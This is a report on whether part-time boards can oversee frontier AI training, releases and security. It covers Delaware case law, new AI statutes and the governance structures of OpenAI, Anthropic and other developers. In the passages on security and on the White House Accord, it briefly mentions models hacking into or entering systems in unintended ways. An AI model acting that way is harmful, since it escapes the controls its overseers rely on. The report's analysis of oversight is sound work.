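# Board Oversight of Frontier AI Risk: Can Directors Judge Training Runs, Releases and Security for Themselves?

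## What a board of directors does and what the law expects it to know

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a handful of times a year, while full-time executives run the business. At a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, the board can forbid the training or release of a dangerous model. But the people who know enough to say whether it should are the company's own researchers, who answer to the executives the board supervises. Whether a part-time board can judge such work without simply accepting management's account depends on the technology, the people, and the law, which determines what directors may do and how much they must find out first.

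### The board and its decisions

Delaware corporate law governs most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, which are both incorporated there. Section 141(a) of the state's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless its certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Directors make decisions by majority vote, including whether to hire or fire the chief executive. Stockholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors, with or without cause. The statute does not require directors to understand the company's business, but the certificate or bylaws may add qualifications, so an AI developer could require some directors to have technical training.

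A board may delegate work to a committee of one or more directors. The committee can exercise nearly all of the full board's powers, to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, so three or four people could lawfully hold the power to halt a release. Companies usually staff such committees with independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to the company other than their board seat. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are special arrangements on top of this general law.

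Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, but directors of these companies must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. This form makes it easier to defend giving up revenue for safety. It adds little to what directors must know, and it gives members of the public no right to sue if the board balances these interests badly.

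The decisions that matter most for frontier AI risk concern training runs, releases and security. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further. This includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A release makes the model available outside the company, to everyone or to selected customers. The company often starts using the model itself before then, which is called internal deployment. Security measures are the controls that stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and keep the model inside the systems it has permission to use.

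Directors rely on what executives tell them about training runs, releases and security. In this report, "leadership framing" means the executives' choice of which facts to present, in what order and with what interpretation. It need not involve lying, or even an intention to mislead. The best-known Delaware case on uninformed directors is largely about framing.

### Informed decisions and protected reliance

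Courts initially defer to directors under the business judgement rule, a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision served the company. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official explanation of the law, the rule holds even if the decision later proves unwise, provided that most of the directors had no conflicting interest. A judge reviewing the release of a harmful model would therefore examine how the directors made the decision, not whether it was a good one, and would intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in their position would do.

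The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, fell below even that standard. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, negotiated a sale to the financier Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $38. Van Gorkom had proposed the price himself, based on asking the company's controller whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it within about five years, largely from Trans Union's cash flow. That calculation did not establish what the company was worth. He told his senior managers of the offer an hour before the board met. All but two of them opposed it, and the chief financial officer, Donald Romans, thought the price too low.

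The directors then listened to Van Gorkom for twenty minutes. They had no written summary, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study. He did not tell them how he had arrived at $55 or that the figure had been his idea. The Delaware Supreme Court observed in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that he had framed the choice as whether $55 was a fair price that stockholders should have the chance to accept, rather than whether it was the highest price available. After about two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

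Four of the five outside directors were chief executives and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school, though none was an investment banker or a trained financial analyst. The court still found them grossly negligent and ordered judgement against them. It faulted them mostly for failing to question Romans, who was in the room. No director asked him why he placed $55 at the bottom of his range, whether they could see his study, or whether his department could produce a proper valuation in the 36 hours that remained. The court reasoned that, if asked, Romans would have explained that his figures were rough and tested only whether a buyout was feasible, and that senior managers widely thought the offer inadequate.

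The parallel with AI is fairly close. A chief executive may ask the board whether a new model passes the company's release criteria but not whether those criteria are strict enough, which is the harder question. Safety staff may disagree with the recommendation, as Trans Union's managers did, and the directors may never hear of it. When the directors learn the facts also matters. Trans Union's board met again on the deal in October and January, and the defendants argued that these meetings made the decision informed. The court judged the September vote on what the directors knew in September, and then found that the later steps had not repaired it. In October the board had approved amendments without seeing them, and the amendments differed considerably from Van Gorkom's description. On that reasoning, directors who approve a release before studying the test results have not made an informed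 decision.

But the court required surprisingly little. It expressly declined to require an outside valuation, and remarked that insiders are often better placed than outsiders to gather the relevant information. That is consistent with section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, under which a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records and on information, opinions or reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf. As the section is worded, good faith is the only stated condition for relying on officers and employees, so a director who relies on management has, if anything, fewer conditions to meet than one who brings in an independent specialist.

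The courts have limited directors' protection when they rely on reports. Under *Van Gorkom*, a report must be pertinent to the decision at hand, and directors owe it "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's speech did not qualify because he did not know the terms of the agreement he was describing, and Romans's remarks did not qualify because they did not concern value. Uebler (2020) noted that the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, has also limited the full protection to disinterested directors facing claims that they breached their duty of care. The law firm Skadden (2014) saw a gap in the protection of even conscientious directors after *Rural Metro*, in which a board had failed to supervise a financial adviser with conflicts of interest.

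Lawyers already apply section 141(e) to AI. *Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, advises that directors can rely on a chief technology officer, or someone in a similar post, for updates on the company's use of AI and its risks. That advice is for companies in general, most of which buy AI from others. At a frontier developer, the equivalent officer has probably built the model and may want to release it. The statute does not distinguish between the two situations. A director who knew that the officer had a strong personal stake, or that colleagues disputed the report, would find it harder to claim good faith, but the law leaves it to directors to notice such problems.

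The Trans Union directors would probably not have to pay damages today either. Under section 102(b)(7), Delaware now lets a corporation include a clause in its certificate that frees directors from personal monetary liability for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit. Under a separate line of cases, a failure to find something out can amount to disloyalty, so directors can still be personally liable for it.

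### The duty of oversight

Boards vote on few decisions, and much of what could go wrong at an AI developer happens in decisions that never reach a director, such as when an engineer loosens a network restriction on a test environment or a team lets a training run continue past a worrying result. The duty of oversight covers these decisions too. It requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and to respond to the reports they receive.

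The duty takes its popular name from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders brought a derivative suit, meaning that they sued the directors on the company's behalf. Until then, directors could cite a 1963 Delaware Supreme Court ruling that they had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" without cause for suspicion. Chancellor William Allen read that ruling narrowly. He held that directors may assume employees are honest until they have reason to think otherwise, but must still try in good faith to ensure that an adequate information and reporting system exists.

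Caremark's directors had a reporting system. Lawyers regularly reviewed the company's guide to contracts with doctors, there was an internal audit plan, the accountants at Price Waterhouse had found no material weakness in the company's controls, and employees had a confidential hotline. Experts had told the board that the contested practices were lawful. The directors apparently did not know about the particular payments that led to the indictments, and Allen did not think they could be faulted for that. He called the claims against them extremely weak and approved a settlement that consisted mainly of modest promises about future compliance. The decision that established the duty therefore also shows how easily a board can satisfy it. Allen left the level of detail in the system to the directors' business judgement, and accepted that under any system senior officers might sometimes mislead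 the board. Directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test and divided it into two parts. Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. The court also treated such a breach as bad faith and therefore disloyal, so a section 102(b)(7) clause cannot protect directors from damages for it.

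For years such claims almost always failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Inspectors had found problems at its plants from 2009 onwards, and in 2014 the company received ten positive tests for the bacterium. According to the complaint, none of this reached the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject, and no protocol requiring managers to send it safety reports. The minutes show that directors did hear about a favourable report from a Texas environmental regulator in April 2014 and a successful outside sanitation audit that September. They first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a recall had begun.

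The lower court had dismissed the case, reasoning that the company had safety controls and the plaintiff was merely complaining that they had not worked. The Supreme Court reversed because the board had made no effort to have anyone tell it what those controls were finding. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the central holding is that a board that makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business has not made the good-faith effort that *Caremark* requires. The court also thought that nominal compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules was no evidence of monitoring by the board, as Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019) point out in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*. It doubted that one outside director, W. J. Rankin,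 could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. Rankin had retired as the company's finance chief, owed his career to the chief executive's family, and had a university building named after him through a campaign the family led.

The Boeing case of 2021 applied this reasoning to a much larger company with a far more distinguished board. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the alleged failures matched the two branches of the test: the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash of October 2018, and it ignored the red flags between that crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety. Managers occasionally reported to the directors on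 safety, but at their own discretion and mostly favourably. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn did not accept such reports as a system of oversight. After the first crash, the directors largely took management's word that the aircraft was safe.

This part of Delaware law bears most directly on how executives frame information for the board. *Marchand* and *Boeing* both imply that a board cannot let executives decide whether the company's most serious hazard appears on the agenda. Some reporting has to be compulsory and regular, and it has to include bad results as well as good ones.

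Both rulings came on motions to dismiss, which limits the weight they can carry. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so neither court found that any director had actually broken the duty. Most reported oversight decisions came at the same early stage, according to a survey in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Directors’ Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009). Directors who lose at that point usually settle, and Boeing's did so for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. The Harvard Forum's *Boeing* (2021) places the Boeing ruling in a series of recent decisions that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after a product-safety disaster. The threat is real enough to change behaviour, but so far it has mainly reached boards that had almost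 no evidence of oversight to show a judge.

### Business risk and the limit set by Citigroup

Ice cream and airliners are subject to detailed safety regulation, but many of the most serious decisions about a frontier model are not, or were not until very recently. This difference matters a great deal under Delaware law.

The leading authority is a 2009 Court of Chancery ruling on Citigroup. The bank had lost billions of dollars on securities tied to subprime mortgages, and stockholders argued that its directors had ignored clear warnings about the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and the warnings were mostly public signs of a worsening economy, not evidence that anyone at the bank was breaking the law. More fundamentally, he distinguished the duty to watch for fraud and illegality from the duty the plaintiffs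 wanted him to enforce, which was to recognise that the company was taking too much risk. Companies earn their returns by taking risks. A judge who held directors liable for misjudging one would be second-guessing a business decision with hindsight, which the business judgement rule exists to prevent. Chandler did not rule out such a claim, but his reasoning makes one very hard to win.

Suppose a developer trains a model with dangerous hacking abilities and uses it inside the company under weak safeguards, and no statute forbids this. A stockholder who sued after a disaster would face the *Citigroup* objection that the board took a bad gamble and lost. The stockholder would reply that, for a company whose only product is frontier models, a model that causes mass harm is like listeria at Blue Bell. Bafus, Bell and Grasso lean towards this view in *AI in the Boardroom*, warning that directors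 may face personal liability for systematic failures of oversight where AI is a mission-critical risk. That reading is reasonable, but *Marchand* refers to a "compliance issue", which presupposes a rule to comply with. A court would accept the stockholder's case much more readily if the developer had also broken a law.

### What the AI statutes add

Frontier AI developers now have some specific laws to comply with. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk by reference to events such as the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or damage above $1 billion. The framework must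 cover the release of models, their internal use and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

This weakens the *Citigroup* defence, because failing to follow the published framework now breaks the law, and under *Caremark* a board must monitor compliance with the framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for such companies, but directors may not treat it as a cost of doing business. As the State of Delaware explains the duty of loyalty, a director cannot cause the corporation to violate the law to make a profit. A board that knowingly approved a release in breach of the framework would face far greater legal risk than one that approved a reckless release the framework permitted.

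A weakness of SB 53 is that the company writes its own framework, in practice through the same executives who later report on whether the company has kept to it. The framework must describe internal governance practices, but the law does not require the board to approve it or to receive test results. The law mentions directors mainly in its whistleblower provisions. A large developer must run a channel through which employees who work on catastrophic risk can raise concerns anonymously, and must share those concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a particular officer or director, that person is left out. The provision is narrow and the company runs the channel itself, but it gives directors some information that executives have not chosen to show them.

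New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does less for boards. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to name senior personnel responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the text close to California's. The amended text centres on a published framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Its duties fall on the developer as a company. For directors, the main effect is that the company has a second set of legal obligations, which gives them a second reason to want a reporting system that works.

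The European Union goes further in addressing how a company organizes its oversight. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a way to show compliance. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company assigns oversight of these risks to a committee of its management body "in its supervisory function" (in American terms, the board) or to another suitable independent body. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, who does not run those businesses, supports and monitors them, and someone such as the head of internal audit assures the supervisory body that the whole process is adequate. This last role matters most for directors because it gives them someone inside the company whose job is to check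 management's account. The Code is voluntary, however. Meta refused to sign it, and a company may try to satisfy the AI Act by other means.

### How much a board must find out for itself

Before a release, a careful lawyer would tell the directors of a frontier developer to set up a committee, or a fixed place on the agenda, for catastrophic risk. The lawyer would also recommend a written rule that requires managers to report specified information, such as dangerous-capability results, serious incidents and departures from the safety framework, whether or not the managers think it important. The directors should get the papers in time to read them, question the staff who did the work, and keep minutes that show they did so. They must also act on any red flag. A board that did all this would have gone well beyond the boards of Trans Union and Blue Bell, and a court would be very unlikely to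 hold its members liable, however badly the release turned out.

Delaware law does not require directors to commission their own tests, hire an outside evaluator, meet safety researchers without an executive present, or have anyone on the board who could read the underlying results. They may do all of these things, and section 141(e) would protect their reliance on a carefully chosen expert, but they may instead rely in good faith on the head of research. The law requires them only to set up a reporting channel and ask sensible questions of the people who report through it. Management will normally have designed the tests, set the thresholds and written the summary that the board receives.

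The remedy is similarly limited, because an oversight suit recovers only the company's losses. Chief Justice Leo Strine acknowledged this in *Marchand* when he recorded the three deaths and then described the harm to stockholders as less consequential but necessary to the litigation. If a model injured many people but cost its developer little, Delaware's courts would have few damages to award in such a suit. A director who asks only what the law requires will therefore ask mainly about dangers to the company.

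## Who oversees frontier AI risk at the main companies

Oversight of AI risk at the main frontier developers differs most in who picks the overseers and who can overrule them. Delaware law lets companies build stronger oversight than it requires, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. OpenAI has given a four-person committee of its non-profit parent the power to hold back a model, and Anthropic has given an outside trust the right to choose most of its directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models) rely on ordinary boards, and their founders hold enough votes to decide who sits on them. In September 2026 executives of all five companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for an independent board committee on AI safety at each company.

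### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, the year after its board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was at first a member but left the same year, which outsiders saw as making the committee more independent, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. OpenAI described the committee's new design in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), after the committee's 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

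Under the 2024 design, company leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on post-release monitoring. Most of this information passes through executives. The company also promised "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which could give directors a second view of the same facts. Its announcement does not specify who picks the representatives or whether their managers attend.

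Together with the full board, the SSC could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. The committee would also approve a new framework that set the criteria for launching a model. For o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it reviewed both the launch criteria and the test results.

The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to block OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI wanted the change so that it could raise capital more easily. The attorneys general's main condition was that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026), the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds only 26% of the company's equity but can appoint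 and remove all of its directors. The SSC belongs to the Foundation, so it formally sits above the company whose releases it reviews.

Kolter serves on the Foundation's board but not the company's. O'Brien notes that California's long memorandum of understanding with OpenAI names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The memorandum gives Kolter "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. These rights are valuable, but they let him see only what the company's directors see, so if executives have framed a problem misleadingly for the directors, he gets the same framing.

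Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum also lets the SSC require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is probably the committee's most important power, because executives have a great deal of influence over those thresholds. A committee that could act only when a model crossed one would be bound by management's definition of danger.

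It is hard to say how much of this was new. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, which he described as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than the authority to delay releases that OpenAI announced in 2024, and weaker still than the power to halt them set out in the memorandum. The agreements did make the arrangement harder to undo, because OpenAI can no longer change it alone, but the company could ask the attorneys general for new terms. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI do so if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing at a good price.

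Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can intervene, so a release seems to go ahead unless the committee objects. To stop an unsafe release, its four members, who have other jobs, must notice the problem and act before the launch date, relying largely on briefings from the leadership that wants to go ahead.

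Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever halted a release or required mitigations. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. The committee may have found every model acceptable, privately imposed tough conditions, or approved releases it had doubts about. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

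The committee may also struggle to resist management, for two reasons. First, without its own staff, it has to rely on the company's researchers to interpret the company's results. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter in 2025, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Second, the two boards overlap. At the time of the agreements, every committee member except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the other three could outvote him. Aprill thinks that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote, as Kolter does.

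The Foundation's own board is best placed to override the SSC, since it can normally decide who serves on its committees. The Foundation is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders who could vote its directors out. That shields the SSC from investors, but it also means that only the attorneys general could do much if the Foundation's directors became too close to management.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

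Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove four of the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors therefore have no vote on who the trustees are. However, Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

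The trust's share of the board grew in stages. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quoted the announcement in an online discussion and said that the trust "kinda" elects a majority.

His caution was reasonable, because by early October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to loops. The trust's three remaining directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three directors were the chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by the preferred investors. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the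 chief executive break ties. If the trust's three directors had wanted to block a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter himself. The rule predates Anthropic's stock market listing, but it shows that the trust's one-seat majority depends on filling every seat promptly.

The trust itself has been short of members. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other two trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, so one of the five seats was still empty. Trustees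 who can go on to senior jobs at Anthropic are less detached than the phrase "financially disinterested" implies, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while he was a trustee.

Trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. They do not run the company and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, they cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release that management favoured, the trust would have to persuade its four directors to vote against the release, or replace them with others who would. The threat of removal gives trustees real influence over the company's general direction, but it is poorly suited to decisions that must be made within days. The trustees would also first have to learn about the planned release.

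Anthropic's prospectus, published ahead of its listing, revealed that the board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, were both chosen by the trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* and loops's list of directors. The full board can forbid a release by majority vote, as any Delaware board can, but it is less clear whether management has to bring release decisions to it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. OpenAI's committee does have a written power over releases, though nobody can tell whether it uses it.

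Management also has a strong position on the board, which Daniela Amodei chairs. Because the trust elects a majority of directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt it from having a fully independent committee on nominations and governance. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put her on that committee. The trust exists partly to check executives, yet its control of the board makes it legally possible for an executive to help oversee the board's governance. This does little practical harm as long as the trustees decide independently how to fill the four seats they control.

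### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A separate company called Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. That percentage stays the same however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement by the commentator thezvi.

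Seven co-founders control Founder LLC and decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each continuing founder has one vote, so with all seven present, four people can decide any general shareholder vote. Class A shareholders together have the remaining 49.9% of votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders also hold more than 240 million Class A shares each, including stock options, so their combined voting power is presumably well above 50.1%.

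This protects Anthropic from investors who might press it to release models faster. The prospectus warns them that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and they have few ways to retaliate. But the same shares also protect the founders, several of whom are the executives who decide what to train and release. If the founders put profit or speed ahead of caution, outside shareholders could not stop them, and the trust would be the only internal check that did not depend on the founders' votes.

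Much therefore depends on whether anyone can remove the trust, and published accounts differ. In June 2026 Fortune described a paper that argued Anthropic had a better structure than OpenAI, but said that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which is not public. Thezvi later concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

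If all three are right, the listing moved the power to override the trust from investors to insiders. It probably did so through Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders and carry votes on a few special matters but no right to profits. Employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Such employees might well defend the trust against a founder who had lost interest in safety, but they might also side with founders they know against trustees they have hardly met. OpenAI's employees did something similar in 2023, when they revolted against the directors who had dismissed Altman. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to Anthropic's structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, so nobody could abolish the trust on a whim. But the people the trust is supposed to restrain are also the best placed to organise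 that agreement.

The prospectus also provides for a time when most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. The directors would then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers. The trust would have no comparable rival for control of the company. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety, which would matter much more then than it does now. The filing also allows for someone else acquiring the trust's share, in which case directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

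### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other three companies, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, have no trust or non-profit above their boards. Their directors have the usual legal powers, and their founders hold many of the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin own shares that carry ten votes each, which have long given them together a narrow majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of shares and is its chief executive and board chair. Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, whose 2026 stock market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times.

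An independent director at Meta who wants to block a release may be opposing Mark Zuckerberg, who can vote that director off the board. The position at SpaceX looks similar. Alphabet differs slightly because a worried director there could in principle ask the controlling founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, while nobody can overrule Zuckerberg in this way.

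Shareholder activists tried for years to raise child safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. This suggests that outside shareholders have little power to make a founder-controlled company address a danger before it becomes expensive. However, a different board might have made the same choices, and the case does not concern catastrophic risk from frontier models.

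Anthropic's founders hold a similar share of the votes, but four of them have to agree, and the trust can still choose most of the board. The table below compares the companies as of early December 2026. The Accord in the table is the agreement signed at the White House.

| Company | Overseeing body | Who chooses its members | What it receives | What it can stop | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
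| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board | Leadership briefings on major releases, technical reports, contact with safety teams | A release, even of a model within the company's thresholds | The Foundation's board, within the terms agreed with the attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The board, with a safety and risk committee of two | The trust elects four directors; the founders' votes decide the other three | Under the Accord, reports from control teams and auditors | Anything, by majority vote of the board | The trust, by replacing its four directors; founders and employees together can reportedly overrule the trust |
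| Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | The board, with an independent committee promised under the Accord | Shareholders, with founders holding the decisive votes | Under the Accord, reports from control teams and auditors | Anything, by majority vote of the board | The founders, by replacing directors |

### How the published frameworks scored

Developers also describe their oversight in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from an earlier proposal that adapted for AI the risk management practices of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

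The gap between the typical company's commitments and the best made by any company was widest in governance. The researchers took the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combined these into a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the best practice among its rivals. For risk governance the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%. For risk analysis, which covers measuring danger and setting limits, the ceiling was only 39%. Most companies could therefore have improved their governance without any scientific advance, by making commitments that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

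The study assessed board oversight as one part of governance, alongside decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. Overall, it found that independent oversight was "largely absent". The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, the board's in-house check on management. It was also often unclear from a company's framework who had the final decision, or a veto, over steps such as pausing development, and whether the board had any role.

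Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so their scores would be too low for a company that did more than it had written down and too high for one that ignored its own policy. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The standard is also demanding, since it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

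Some of these findings are out of date because of events in 2026. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, though a new committee would improve a company's result in a study of this kind only after the company had written it into its framework. The zeros for internal audit will be out of date at any company that sets up the internal team it promised under the Accord. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, so it gives no reason to revise their scores. California's SB 53 should also raise some scores, at least for documentation, because it requires large developers to describe their internal governance in their frameworks.

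### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

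1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not hack into or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
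4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

The fourth layer could change what directors know. Company leadership briefs the committee under OpenAI's 2024 design, whereas the Accord has both the people who run the controls and the people who check them report to it. That would make it harder for a chief executive to keep a bad result off the agenda. The first layer also matters because it covers training. The SSC's explicit power is to halt releases, but a model can do damage inside a company before anyone proposes to release it.

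Progress since then has mainly been the setting of deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House announced the deadlines afterwards (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

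The order of these steps is awkward because each company will hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The companies set the standards and choose the auditors. The board committee's first task is to review compliance, which is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

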